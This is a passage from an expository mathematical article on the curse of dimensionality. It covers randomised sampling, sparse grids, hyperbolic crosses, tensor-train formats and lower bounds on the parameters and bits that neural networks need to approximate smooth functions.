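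The corresponding question for integration stayed open much longer. Henryk Woźniakowski posed it in 2003, and Sengelen Sevim proved in 2026 that integrating these functions also suffers from the curse. The lower bound grows far more slowly, roughly like 1.105^d, which is only about 22,000 at d = 100. Novak and Sengelen Sevim then studied a smaller class of trigonometric functions, also allowing evaluations outside the cube. They found that with b^d evaluations, the worst-case error tends to 1 as d grows if b is below the same base of about 1.105, and to 0 if b is above it.

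### An infinitely smooth class without the curse

A bound of 1 on every partial derivative still allows a function to be steep in high dimensions. Novak and Sengelen Sevim give the example x₁x₂⋯x_d, which satisfies the bound for derivatives of every order. At the corner where all variables equal 1, its slope in each variable is 1, so it climbs at a rate of √d along the diagonal. Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2013), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II*, proved the curse for other classes of infinitely differentiable functions, provided that the bounds on successive derivatives are large enough. Whether the curse occurs therefore depends on the size of the bounds as well as the number of derivatives.

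Vybíral (2013), in *Weak and quasi-polynomial tractability of approximation of infinitely differentiable functions*, found a class of functions for which the curse disappears. In this class, for each order j, the maximum absolute values of all partial derivatives of order j, each divided by the factorials in Taylor's formula, sum to at most 1. For j = 1, this means that the maximum absolute slopes in the d coordinate directions sum to at most 1, whereas Novak and Woźniakowski's class allows each of them to be 1.

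One Taylor polynomial is then enough for the whole cube. No coordinate is more than 1/2 from the centre, so a polynomial of total degree p has an error of at most 2^(−(p+1)). C(d + p, p) function values near the centre are enough to estimate its coefficients as accurately as necessary. For ε = 0.01 we need p = 6, which takes 230,230 samples for 20 variables and about 1.7 billion for 100. For a fixed ε, the number of samples grows like a power of d, here d⁶, and the exponent increases with the logarithm of 1/ε. Complexity theorists call this quasi-polynomial growth.

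Vybíral's class, however, leaves out functions that depend strongly on many variables at once. For example, the ten-factor product (x₁ + x₂ − 1)(x₃ + x₄ − 1)⋯ in 20 variables has C(10, 7)·2^7 = 15,360 nonzero partial derivatives of order 7, each of which reaches 1. The product has to be divided by 15,360 to belong to the class, and it is then so small that approximating it by zero is enough for almost any practical accuracy. Vybíral's condition therefore restricts how the variables interact as much as it restricts smoothness.

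### Random sample points

All the lower bounds so far concern the worst-case error of deterministic methods. A randomised method draws new random points for each function, and its error is averaged over the draws. Randomisation removes the curse for integration. The average of f at n random points has an expected squared error equal to the variance of f divided by n. A Lipschitz function in the class above varies by at most 1 over the cube, so its variance is at most 1/4. With 1,600 random points, the root mean squared error is at most 0.0125 for any number of variables. A deterministic method needs more than 10^31 samples to guarantee the same accuracy for 20 variables.

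Every draw of the points still has fooling functions. But the function is now fixed before the points are drawn, so no single fooling function can be zero at all of them for most draws. If the same draw is reused for every function, the lower bound applies again.

Smoothness can also speed up the random method. Bakhvalov showed in 1959 that the best randomised error for integration is of order n^(−m/d − 1/2). Novak describes a method that achieves this by using half of the samples to approximate f, integrating the approximation exactly, and using random points only to estimate the integral of the remainder. When d is much larger than m, m/d is negligible and nearly all of the benefit comes from the randomness.

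Approximating f itself is different, because random points have to land close to every place where f might have a bump. Divide the cube into q^d cells and let f be zero except for one bump of height 1/(2q) in a randomly chosen cell, pointing up or down with equal probability. A method that takes at most q^d/2 samples misses the bump with probability at least 1/2. When it misses, it gives the same answer for both directions, so its maximum error is at least 1/(2q) on average. The expected maximum error overall is therefore at least 1/(4q). For q = 20 and d = 20, even 5 × 10^25 random samples leave an expected error of at least 0.0125 for some Lipschitz function. The bump hardly affects the integral, because it occupies a tiny part of the cube.

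Krieg and Ullrich report a result by Robert Kunsch that the curse persists for randomised approximation of infinitely smooth functions in the maximum norm, even when every partial derivative is at most 1 and the method can use any linear measurements.

In other settings, randomness does help with approximation. Krieg and Ullrich discuss a class of functions whose mixed derivatives have bounded mean square, for which every deterministic method suffers from the curse. If the error is also measured in mean square, on the order of d^(ln(1/ε)) random samples are enough, or about d^2.3 for ε = 0.1. *Breaking the Curse for Uniform Approximation in Hilbert Spaces* (2017) gives an example for the maximum norm in which the number of random linear measurements needed grows no faster than d(1 + log d)/ε².

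## Can a better choice of products avoid the curse?

No choice of products removes the curse for a whole smoothness class, so avoiding it requires an additional assumption about f. Sparse grids require f to have bounded mixed derivatives. Most products then contribute almost nothing, so the method leaves them out. Low-rank formats keep all q^d products but require that a small set of numbers determine all the weights. If f satisfies the relevant assumption, either approach can reduce the count to a few thousand numbers for eight variables.

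### Hats on several scales

Sparse grids start from a different basis for functions of one variable. Suppose f is zero at 0 and 1. Level 1 has one hat, which peaks at 1/2 and falls to 0 at both ends of the interval. Level 2 has two hats, half as wide, with peaks at 1/4 and 3/4. Level l has 2^(l−1) hats, with peaks at the odd multiples of h = 2^(−l). Levels 1 to L together have 2^L − 1 hats, and their weighted sums give the same functions as weighted sums of ordinary hats with spacing 2^(−L). This hierarchical basis is therefore just as accurate as the ordinary one, but its weights behave differently.

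The weight of a hierarchical hat is not the value of f at its peak but only a correction to the coarser levels, which join f(x − h) and f(x + h) by a straight line. For a hat with its peak at x, the weight is

f(x) − (f(x − h) + f(x + h))/2.

If the second derivative of f is at most 1 in size, this correction is at most (2h)²/8 = h²/2, by the interpolation bound for spacing 2h. The bound on the weights therefore shrinks by a factor of 4 with each level.

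With d variables, each basis function is a product of one hierarchical hat per variable, and the hats can come from different levels. A product with levels l₁, …, l_d is narrow in the variables with a high level and wide in the others. Its weight results from applying the correction formula in each variable in turn, and each application contributes a factor of h²/2 and a second derivative in that variable. Bungartz and Griebel (2004), in *Sparse grids*, the standard survey of the method, prove that the weight is at most

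2^(−d) · 4^(−(l₁ + … + l_d)) · M,

where M is the largest absolute value of the derivative taken twice in every variable.

This bound is useful only if M is finite, which means assuming mixed smoothness. The Korobov class, named after a 1959 paper by Nikolai Korobov, contains the functions that are zero on the boundary of the cube and have bounded mixed derivatives of order up to 2 in each variable. *New Error Bounds for Deep ReLU Networks Using Sparse Grids* (Montanelli and Du, 2017) points out that in two variables the class bounds derivatives up to the fourth-order one taken twice in x₁ and twice in x₂. For eight variables, ordinary smoothness of order 2 bounds 45 partial derivatives (counting f itself), while mixed smoothness bounds 3^8 = 6,561, the highest of order 16.

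### Which products to leave out

The products with levels l₁, …, l_d form a group of 2^(l₁ + … + l_d − d) members. Their bumps don't overlap, so together they change the approximation at any point by no more than the largest single weight. For eight variables, the group with level 5 in every variable has 2^32 members, or about 4.3 billion. The limit on their weights is 4^32 ≈ 2 × 10^19 times smaller than the limit for the single product of level-1 hats, so dropping the whole group barely changes the approximation.

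Both the size of a group and the bound on its weights depend only on the sum of its levels. Bungartz and Griebel treat the selection as a packing problem, in which each group has a cost (its number of members) and a benefit (its possible contribution). The ratio of benefit to cost falls as the sum of the levels rises, so the best selection keeps every group up to some fixed sum. The usual rule is

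l₁ + … + l_d ≤ L + d − 1.

A product can then have level L in one variable only if it has level 1 in all the others. The selected products form a sparse grid. Sergei Smolyak used the same construction for numerical integration in 1963, and Christoph Zenger introduced sparse grids for differential equations in 1991. *Interpolating amplitudes* (2024) describes another way to build sparse grids, the combination technique, which adds and subtracts several small full grids.

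To count the products, suppose that the levels add up to d + i, so that i extra levels are distributed among d variables. There are C(d − 1 + i, d − 1) ways to do this, and each of these groups has 2^i members. The total is

N = Σ 2^i · C(d − 1 + i, d − 1), with i running from 0 to L − 1.

The full grid with the same finest level has (2^L − 1)^d products.

| Variables d | Finest level L | Sparse grid | Full grid |
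|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9,217 | 1,046,529 |
| 3 | 10 | 47,103 | about 1.1 × 10^9 |
| 4 | 10 | 178,177 | about 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 8 | 5 | 6,401 | about 8.5 × 10^11 |

A similar selection works for Fourier modes. In 1960, Konstantin Babenko proposed keeping only the products of waves whose frequencies multiply to at most a fixed limit, ignoring signs and counting frequency 0 as 1. With two variables and a limit of 10, this keeps 149 of the 441 products with frequencies from −10 to 10. The selection includes the frequencies (10, 1) and (5, 2) but not (10, 10). On a plot with one axis per frequency, the selected points lie between hyperbolas and form a cross, so the selection is called a hyperbolic cross.

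How much accuracy does the selection cost? Take the bump f = 4x₁(1 − x₁) · 4x₂(1 − x₂) ⋯ 4x₈(1 − x₈), which has height 1 at the centre of the cube. At the point where every coordinate is 1/3, we can calculate the approximations by hand. One hat of each level has height 2/3 there, and its weight is 4 · 4^(−l), so level l contributes (8/3) · 4^(−l) in each variable. The true value is (8/9)^8 ≈ 0.390. Adding up the products in each basis gives:

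| Basis | Terms | Value at the point |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid, 3 hats per axis | 6,561 | 0.233 |
| Sparse grid, L = 5 | 6,401 | 0.328 |
| Full grid, 7 hats per axis | 5,764,801 | 0.344 |
| Full grid, 31 hats per axis | about 8.5 × 10^11 | 0.387 |

The sparse grid is much less accurate than the full grid with the same finest level, but it has 6,401 terms, and a full grid needs millions to be slightly more accurate.

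### Why the growth with d remains exponential

For fixed d and large L, the sparse grid has about 2^L · L^(d−1)/(d − 1)! terms, and its error in the maximum norm is of order 4^(−L) · L^(d−1). An error of ε therefore requires N of order

ε^(−1/2) · |log₂ ε|^(3(d−1)/2),

where a full grid requires ε^(−d/2). The power of 1/ε is the same as for one variable, but the number of variables is still in the exponent of the logarithm. Bungartz and Griebel conclude that sparse grids lessen the curse without overcoming it completely.

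Suppose we scale the Korobov class so that the greatest height its functions can reach is 1. For eight variables, the error bounds in the survey then guarantee an error of at most 1% with a sparse grid of L = 13, which has about 300 million terms. The full grid needs 7 × 10^16 terms. For sixteen variables, the sparse grid needs L = 21 and about 5 × 10^15 terms, while the full grid needs 2 × 10^43. Doubling the number of variables from eight to sixteen thus multiplies the sparse count by about 16 million. These counts come from upper bounds on the error, so fewer terms may be enough.

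The number of points also grows exponentially with d if f isn't zero on the boundary of the cube, because every face and edge then needs its own sparse grid. Even the coarsest grid has 3^d points, which is 3.5 billion for 20 variables. No choice of products can avoid exponential growth for all functions with bounded mixed derivatives. These include the functions whose partial derivatives of every order are at most 1 in absolute value, and approximating those already takes at least 2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements.

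The appropriate error measure for partial differential equations is often the energy norm, which averages the squared errors in the slopes. In this norm, Bungartz and Griebel can drop still more products, and the logarithmic factors disappear, leaving N of order 1/ε. For four variables and L = 10, the count falls from 178,177 to 24,321. However, their bound on the number of terms contains the factor (d/2) · e^d, which doesn't depend on ε but grows exponentially with d. At the time of the survey, they could handle equations with up to 18 variables.

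A stronger assumption removes the dependence on d. Dũng and Griebel (2015), in *Hyperbolic Cross Approximation in Infinite Dimensions*, studied functions that become smoother from one variable to the next. Variable j has a smoothness index r_j, and the cross keeps a term with frequencies s₁, s₂, … only if (1 + s₁)^(r₁) · (1 + s₂)^(r₂) ⋯ is at most 1/ε. For ε = 0.01 and r_j = 7, even frequency 1 gives 2^7 = 128, which exceeds the limit of 100, so the approximation treats f as constant in that variable. If the indices rise fast enough, only a few variables matter at any given accuracy, and the number of terms has a bound that holds for any number of such variables, even infinitely many. The result is for mean-square error and depends on knowing which variables matter least.

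### Neural networks on the Korobov class

Most known neural network constructions for the same class copy a sparse grid, so they use as many basis functions as it does. Montanelli and Du build a deep ReLU network that computes the one-variable hat functions, multiplies them in pairs along a binary tree, and adds up the products with the sparse-grid weights. Because the multiplications are approximate, the depth grows like log(1/ε) · log d. The network's size is the sparse grid's size times another factor of log(1/ε) and a factor of log d, and the constant still grows exponentially with d.

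Blanchard and Bennouna (2020), in *The Representation Power of Neural Networks*, achieve a similar result with a network of two hidden layers, which they call shallow. They write each product as the exponential of a sum of logarithms. The first layer approximates the logarithms of the hats, and the second approximates an exponential for each product. Each exponential, like any smooth curve, takes about ε^(−1/2) neurons, up to logarithmic factors. With about ε^(−1/2) products, the total is about ε^(−1) (log(1/ε))^((3d−1)/2) neurons. Only the sparse-grid weights depend on f, so the network has the same number of parameters to adjust as the sparse grid.

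They also give a deeper network with ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 1 hidden layers, which uses a smooth activation function after the first layer. It can multiply d numbers to any desired accuracy with at most 8d neurons, so the number of neurons is of the same order as the number of terms in the sparse grid. *Higher Order Approximation Rates for ReLU CNNs in Korobov Spaces* (Li and Zhang, 2025) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions. For mixed smoothness of order m, the error falls like the depth to the power −m, up to logarithmic factors.

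Blanchard and Bennouna also prove that any method whose parameters change continuously with f needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/2) · (log(1/ε))^((d−1)/2) parameters for the Korobov class. The exponent on the logarithm is three times as large for the sparse grid, so it may be possible to improve on the sparse grid, but such methods cannot avoid a power of the logarithm that grows with d. *Some Super-approximation Rates of ReLU Neural Networks for Korobov Functions* (2025) proves faster rates for deep networks through bit extraction, which packs many numbers into the digits of a single weight. The parameters then no longer change continuously with f, so the lower bound does not apply. Counting parameters also becomes less meaningful, since one weight can hold a lot of information. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality* (2026) therefore counts bits as well, and finds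 that sparse grids have fast rates by both measures.

### A chain of small matrices

Low-rank formats make no selection among the products. Instead, they compress the table of weights c(i₁, …, i_d), which mathematicians call a tensor. The simplest of them, the canonical format, writes f as a sum of r products of one-variable functions, which takes r·d·q numbers. It has an awkward defect. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ requires three products, but

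((1 + t·x₁)(1 + t·x₂)(1 + t·x₃) − 1)/t

uses only two and comes as close to it as we like when t is small. So no best approximation with two products exists, and a fitting algorithm can chase ever larger weights that nearly cancel.

The tensor train avoids this problem. It stores a small matrix G_j(i) for each variable j and each of its q basis functions, and computes a weight by multiplying one matrix per variable:

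c(i₁, …, i_d) = G₁(i₁) · G₂(i₂) ⋯ G_d(i_d).

The first matrix is a single row and the last a single column, so the product is a number. The sizes of the matrices are the ranks of the train. With q = 10, d = 8 and rank 5, each end of the chain takes 10 × 5 = 50 numbers, and each of the six middle variables takes 10 × 5 × 5 = 250. The total is 1,600 numbers instead of 10^8 weights. Some of these are redundant, because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbours doesn't change the product, so the train has 1,425 degrees of freedom.

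The same chain computes the function itself if the matrix entries are functions of one variable. For x₁ + … + x_d, multiplying the row (x₁, 1) by the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (x₂, 1) gives the row (x₁ + x₂, 1). Each further matrix adds one more variable to the sum, so rank 2 is enough for any d.

### What rank measures, and when it blows up

The rank of the chain at a cut after variable k is the smallest number r for which f is a sum of r terms of the form u(x₁, …, x_k) · v(x_{k+1}, …, x_d). It is the number of values computed from the first k variables that the rest of the calculation uses. For the sum x₁ + … + x_d there are two, the running total and the constant 1. For eight variables and q = 10, the weights form a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix when split at the middle cut, so the rank there can be as high as 10,000. For a general function, the rank at the middle cut grows exponentially with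 d.

The rank also depends on the order of the variables. Suppose f = g(x₁, x₂) · g(x₃, x₄) · g(x₅, x₆) · g(x₇, x₈), and writing g as a sum of products takes at least five of them. In the natural order, a cut separates at most one pair, and the train takes 400 numbers. If the odd-numbered variables come first, the middle cut separates all four pairs, so the rank there is 5^4 = 625 and the train takes 1,627,600 numbers.

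*Approximation and learning with compositional tensor trains* (Eigel, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect for random processes in which each step depends only on the one before. The ranks of the joint probability density stay small if the variables are in time order, but can grow exponentially with d if the odd steps come first. For some functions, reordering doesn't help. Consider the Gaussian exp(−Q(x)/2), where Q is a weighted sum of the products x_i·x_j. If Q contains only squares, the rank is 1. If many pairs of variables interact, every cut separates many of those pairs. The paper cites an experiment with 15 variables and fairly weak coupling, in which a relative accuracy of 10^(−4) required ranks of about 100. In the worst case, the ranks needed for a fixed accuracy grow exponentially with d.

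### Trees, and layers of tensor trains

A tensor train is already a composition of simple functions. Each step takes the running row of r numbers and one new variable, and returns r new numbers. A tree tensor network composes functions along a tree. It computes r functions of each variable, combines x₁ with x₂, x₃ with x₄ and so on, and then combines the results in pairs. Each node takes two lists of r numbers and returns r weighted sums of their products. With q = 10, d = 8 and r = 5, the tree needs 1,175 numbers.

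Maharaj and Nair (2026), in *Deep Learning with Learnable Product-Structured Activations*, compare tree tensor networks to neural networks with most of their connections missing. They say tree tensor networks have so far been applied only to simple test problems, because learning the best tree from data is a hard combinatorial problem. Eight variables allow 135,135 binary trees, and 20 variables allow about 8 × 10^21.

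Compositional tensor trains, which Eigel and colleagues studied in December 2025, stack several tensor trains in layers. The inputs are placed in a list h of p numbers. Each layer replaces h with h + ψ(h), where ψ is a tensor train with p outputs, and one entry of the final list is the result. This helps with the Gaussian exp(−Q(x)/2), for example. Suppose the list also contains an entry y that starts at 1, and each of K layers multiplies y by 1 − Q(x)/(2K). The final value of y is (1 − Q(x)/(2K))^K, which approaches the Gaussian as K grows. With 100 layers, the error is about 0.003 if Q stays below 200. The rank of each layer is only proportional to d, because Q is a simple function even when its exponential is not.

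Eigel and colleagues prove that several familiar families fit into this format:

- A single layer can apply any linear map to the inputs, with rank at most p. It can therefore reorder the variables before the next layer, so nobody has to choose the order in advance.
- A polynomial with few terms takes a number of layers proportional to d times the number of terms, with a factor that grows only like the logarithm of the degree.
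- A ReLU network of fixed width and L layers becomes a compositional tensor train with 2L layers, if the one-variable basis consists of 1, x and |x|.

By the last result, the format can match any approximation rate that fixed-width networks achieve, up to a constant factor. The converse is an open question. The format is also universal if the number of layers is unlimited, even with ranks of 2 inside each layer.

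Eigel and colleagues propose two training algorithms, one from optimal control and one based on natural gradient descent, which accounts for how strongly each parameter changes the function. They tested the format on regression tasks, which involve fitting a function to examples, and report that the results demonstrate its expressivity and support the algorithms. The experiments cover particular targets, and no theorem guarantees that training will find a low-rank composition whenever one exists.

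Maharaj and Nair also stack products in layers. Each of their neurons multiplies learned one-variable functions of weighted sums of its inputs. Their networks reached a demanding quality target on all 1,000 test images, while two rival architectures often missed it. But a network that represents an image has only two inputs, the coordinates of a pixel, so this result is weak evidence about high dimensions. They also prove a more relevant result, that the number of parameters grows only like a power of d for functions in which interactions among a few variables dominate.

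### What each method assumes about the function

Mixed smoothness and low rank are different properties. The product sin(2πx₁) ⋯ sin(2πx₈) has rank 1, so 80 numbers describe it if q = 10. But its derivative taken twice in every variable reaches (2π)^16 ≈ 6 × 10^12, about 350,000 times as large as that of the bump 4x₁(1 − x₁) ⋯ 4x₈(1 − x₈), and the error bound for sparse grids is larger by the same factor. A single neuron can represent ReLU(x₁ + … + x₈ − 4), but this function lies outside the Korobov class because its slope jumps where x₁ + … + x₈ = 4.

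| Method | What it assumes about f |
|---|---|
| Sparse grid or hyperbolic cross | Bounded derivatives in all variables at once, and moderate d |
| Cross with a different smoothness for each variable | Smoothness that rises fast enough from variable to variable, in a known order |
| Tensor train | Few terms across every cut, in a known order of the variables |
| Tree tensor network | Few terms across every branch of a known tree |
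| Compositional tensor train | A short sequence of low-rank layers that produces f |

Compositional tensor trains rest on the broadest assumption in the low-rank family, since a single layer is an ordinary tensor train. This assumption is also the hardest to check in advance, because we can test a tensor train's assumption by computing the ranks of f at each cut, but there is no comparable calculation for the number of layers f needs.

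## Does a neural network need fewer parameters for the same class of functions?

Sparse grids and low-rank formats save terms only for functions with special properties. A neural network might do better because its parameters let it adapt its building blocks to f. But this does not help for a whole smoothness class if the parameters depend continuously on f, because every such method, including a neural network, needs N of order ε^(−d/m). Very deep networks can halve the exponent by giving up this continuity, but each weight then needs a very large number of digits.

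### Multiplying with sums and one bend

A tensor-product basis multiplies one-variable functions, but a ReLU network can only form weighted sums and replace negative numbers with zero. Yarotsky (2017), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed that a deep network can still multiply to high accuracy using very few parameters.

The construction starts with x² on the interval from 0 to 1. Let f_j be the function that interpolates x² linearly between neighboring multiples of 2^(−j), so that f_0(x) = x. Going from f_(j−1) to f_j adds a grid point in the middle of each interval, like a new level of hierarchical hats. With h = 2^(−j), the correction at every new grid point a is a² − ((a − h)² + (a + h)²)/2 = −h², so f_(j−1) − f_j is a row of identical teeth of height 4^(−j).

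Depth produces exactly such rows of teeth. Let H be the hat with its peak at 1/2, and let H_j be H applied j times in a row, which has 2^(j−1) teeth of height 1. Then f_(j−1) − f_j = H_j/4^j, and adding up the differences gives

f_j(x) = x − H₁(x)/4 − H₂(x)/16 − … − H_j(x)/4^j.

The error of f_j is largest midway between neighbouring grid points, where it equals 2^(−2j−2). For x = 0.3, the first four sawtooth values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, so f_4(0.3) = 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.00625 − 0.003125 = 0.090625, compared with the true value of 0.09.

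Each application of H takes two neurons. Yarotsky's networks allow connections that skip layers, so every sawtooth can feed directly into the output, and j steps take 2j neurons. Ten steps give an error of about 2.4 × 10^(−7) with 20 neurons, whereas interpolation with a single hidden layer would need 1,024 for the same error.

Multiplication follows from the identity xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. For x and y between 0 and 1, the sum can exceed 1, so the network squares half of each number and doubles the result:

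xy = 2·[((x + y)/2)² − (x/2)² − (y/2)²].

The interpolant f_j never lies below the parabola and exceeds it by at most 4^(−j−1), so the product is off by at most 4^(−j). Getting the error below one millionth takes ten steps, or 60 neurons for the three squares.

A tensor-product term with d factors takes d − 1 multiplications. To compute one term with an error below one in a million, a network needs about 500 neurons for eight variables and about 1,500 for 20. Terms can share partial products, since the network has to compute b_i(x₁)b_j(x₂) only once for all the terms that contain it. With q = 10 and d = 8, about 111 million multiplications are enough for all 100 million terms. Multiplication therefore adds little per term, and the network is large because there are so many terms.

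### Upper bounds for the whole class

Hrushikesh Mhaskar proved in 1996 that a shallow network with a smooth activation function needs only about ε^(−d/m) neurons for the smoothness class of order m. Smooth activation functions can imitate powers directly. If σ has a nonzero second derivative at b, then

(σ(b + hx) − 2σ(b) + σ(b − hx))/(h²σ″(b))

approaches x² as h shrinks. Similar differences of higher order give higher powers, and feeding in weighted sums of the variables gives products. On the order of p^d neurons can therefore reproduce any polynomial of degree p as closely as we like, and such polynomials approximate f with an error of order p^(−m). However, the output weights are of order 1/h², so h = 0.001 means weights in the millions that nearly cancel.

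This trick fails for ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend. Yarotsky instead places a grid with s + 1 points per axis in the cube and a flat-topped bump at each grid point. Each bump is a product of d one-variable functions, and the bumps sum to 1 everywhere. The approximation is the sum of these bumps, each multiplied by the Taylor polynomial of f of total degree m − 1 at its grid point. At any point, this is a weighted average of Taylor polynomials whose centres are at most 1/s away in each coordinate, so the error is at most (d/s)^m/m!. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of ε^(−d/m) terms, as in the cell count.

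Each term is a product of at most d + m − 1 simple factors, which the network computes with approximate multiplications. These return exactly zero when any factor is zero, so bumps that vanish at x add no error there. The network has depth of order log(1/ε) and at most c·ε^(−d/m)·(log(1/ε) + 1) parameters, where c depends on d and m. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019) removed the logarithmic factor from the parameter count in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*. Their network only has to find the coefficients that matter for a given input, so it can do the multiplications once instead of at every grid point.

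For ten variables, m = 2 and ε = 0.01, reserving half of the error for the Taylor step gives s = 100. The grid then has 101^10 ≈ 10^20 points, with 11 coefficients at each. These coefficients are the only weights that depend on f, so the network is in effect a basis expansion and needs as many terms as one, up to constants.

### Why continuous methods can't do better

Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that this order is the best possible if the parameters depend continuously on f. They split an approximation method into a selection, which assigns N numbers to f, and a reconstruction, which turns those numbers into a function g. The selection must be continuous, so a small change in f changes the numbers only slightly. The reconstruction can be anything, including a network of any depth with any activation function, but N must still be at least c·ε^(−d/m).

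The proof needs a family of functions in the class that can vary in more than N independent directions. For Lipschitz functions, we cut the cube into s^d cells with s^d > N. In each cell we put a bump whose height at a point is the distance to the cell's boundary, so it peaks at 1/(2s). We then multiply each bump by its own number between −1 and 1 and add them up. These sums are all Lipschitz, so the class contains a solid ball (here shaped like a cube) with s^d dimensions. On its surface at least one of the numbers is 1 or −1, so every function there reaches 1/(2s) in absolute value.

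The Borsuk–Ulam theorem says that if we continuously assign N numbers to each point on the surface of a ball with more than N dimensions, some pair of opposite points gets the same numbers. For N = 1 and a circle, the number at a point minus the number at the opposite point changes sign when we go halfway round, so it must be zero somewhere on the way. For N = 2, the theorem implies that at any moment, some pair of opposite points on the Earth has the same temperature and air pressure.

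Some function f on the surface of the ball of functions therefore gets the same N parameters as its opposite −f. As with a fooling function, the method returns the same g for both, so its error on at least one of them is at least the height of f, which is 1/(2s). An error below 1/(2s) therefore requires at least s^d parameters, as many as the samples it requires. The grid of cell centres attains both bounds, so no continuous method does appreciably better. For larger m, the same argument with smooth bumps of height proportional to s^(−m) gives the general bound.

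Measuring error in mean square is more forgiving but still requires a parameter count of the same order. The argument above is weaker in this case, because the surface of the ball includes functions with only one bump at full height, and a single bump fills a tiny part of the cube. For classes with bounded derivatives, it shows only that the error is at least of order N^(−m/d − 1/2). *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces* (Siegel, 2024) removed the extra −1/2 from the exponent by using a distorted sphere in place of the ball's surface.

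Siegel's proof starts with at least 2N bumps and picks a random (N + 1)-dimensional subspace of the lists of possible bump heights. Every nonzero list in this subspace has at most N zeros, so multiplying these lists by a large enough factor and capping every entry at 1 and −1 gives at least half of the bumps height 1 or −1. Opposite lists stay opposite, so the Borsuk–Ulam theorem still applies, and the mean-square error is also at least of order N^(−m/d). Siegel proved this rate for Sobolev and Besov classes in every combination of norms for which the question makes sense.

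### Packing many values into one weight

Continuity is a sensible requirement for a numerical method, because data always contain small errors. Training a network need not satisfy it, because training only has to find good weights for one function, regardless of the weights for similar functions. Suppose a method can place a single hat of fixed width, and f consists of two separate hats of nearly equal height. The best place is on the taller one, so a tiny change in f can move the best place to the other. Paul Kainen and colleagues proved in 1999 that the best weights generally depend discontinuously on f, even for networks with one hidden layer.

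If we drop the continuity requirement and allow any reconstruction, counting parameters becomes meaningless. Siegel notes that a space-filling curve can run through the entire class, so a single number is enough to identify each function. Lower bounds then have to come from what a particular kind of network can compute.

For Lipschitz functions of one variable, Yarotsky (2017) obtained a small gain in *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks*. A network five neurons wide with N parameters reaches an error of order 1/(N log N), compared with 1/N for the best method whose parameters depend continuously on the function. The network builds a small library of shapes once and reuses them in many intervals.

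The gain is much larger for very deep networks. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) shows that they reduce the number of parameters for Lipschitz functions of d variables from order ε^(−d) to order ε^(−d/2). The network first interpolates f on a coarse grid with about N patches. It then needs the values of the remaining error on a much finer grid, with about N points in each patch. Rounding these values to multiples of a suitable step makes neighbouring values differ by −1, 0 or 1 steps, so a digit from 0 to 2 can encode each change. One weight stores all the digits of a patch in base 3.

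For example, the changes +1, 0, −1, +1 become the digits 2, 1, 0, 2 and the weight 2/3 + 1/9 + 0/27 + 2/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.802. The network decodes the weight by multiplying it by 3, which gives 2.407. The whole part, 2, is the first digit. Multiplying the remainder 0.407 by 3 gives 1.222, so the next digit is 1, and so on. A few ReLUs can compute the whole part with a very steep ramp. Each digit takes a fixed number of layers, and the same decoder works for all the patches. About N weights with N digits each encode N² values, so the fine grid's spacing and the error are both of order N^(−2/d).

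Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended the method to every m by encoding Taylor coefficients in the weights, which reduces N to order ε^(−d/(2m)). They also showed that plain networks of width 2d + 10 come within a logarithmic factor of this for every m. However, the number of layers has to grow almost in proportion to N.

An error in a weight triples with each digit the network reads, so this method is extremely sensitive to errors. A standard 64-bit number holds about 33 base-3 digits, and anything the decoder reads after that is noise. A slight change in f can also change a rounded value, which shifts the weight by 1/3 if it affects the first digit. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk expect such networks to be hard to train with the usual gradient-based methods. DeVore and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for ReLU networks in general. The functions a network can produce fill the surrounding space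 somewhat like a space-filling curve, which brings some of them closer to any target but makes it harder to find good parameters stably.

ReLU networks of any depth need at least order ε^(−d/(2m)) weights. For any subset of s^d cells, the class contains a function that has a bump in each chosen cell and is zero elsewhere, so a network that approximates the class must be able to produce every pattern of high and low values at the s^d centres. Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum proved in 1995 that a ReLU network with N weights can produce all patterns on at most a constant times N² points, so N² must be at least of order s^d. The bumps have height proportional to s^(−m), and setting this height to order ε makes s^d of order ε^(−d/m), which gives the bound on N. Yarotsky shows that if the depth grows only like a power of log(1/ε), the requirement returns to ε^(−d/m), up to logarithmic factors.

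With constants set to 1, m = 2 and ε = 0.01, the very deep networks need 10^10 parameters instead of 10^20 for 20 variables, and 10^50 instead of 10^100 for 100 variables. The growth with d is still exponential, and choosing a new architecture for each f doesn't remove it. Yarotsky proved that for any d and m there is a single function with m bounded derivatives that needs at least a constant times ε^(−d/(9m)) neurons for arbitrarily small values of ε, whatever the architecture.

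### Counting bits instead of parameters

The ReLU limit does not hold for all activation functions. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk proved that networks with both ReLU and a periodic function such as the sine need on the order of log²(1/ε) weights, only one of which depends on f. Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus had proved a stronger result in 1999: with a specially constructed smooth, increasing activation function, 9d + 3 neurons (183 for 20 variables) can approximate any continuous function of d variables as closely as we like.

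The number of bits has a lower limit that holds for every activation function. If each of the earlier s^d Lipschitz bumps can point either up or down, there are 2^(s^d) possible functions. Any two of them differ by 1/s in at least one cell, so no single g can approximate both with an error below 1/(2s). Each function therefore needs its own code, and 2^(s^d) different codes require s^d bits. For 20 variables and an error below 0.025, that is 20^20 ≈ 10^26 bits, or about 1,700 times all the storage installed worldwide in 2021. For general m, the number of bits is of order ε^(−d/m), a result that goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov.

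Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk worked out where each kind of network keeps this information. For ten variables, m = 2 and ε = 0.01, with constants set to 1, their formulas give:

| Network | Weights that depend on f | Bits in each of these weights |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, continuous selection | 10 billion | about 7 |
| Very deep ReLU, discontinuous selection | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| ReLU and sine, discontinuous selection | 1 | about 66 billion |

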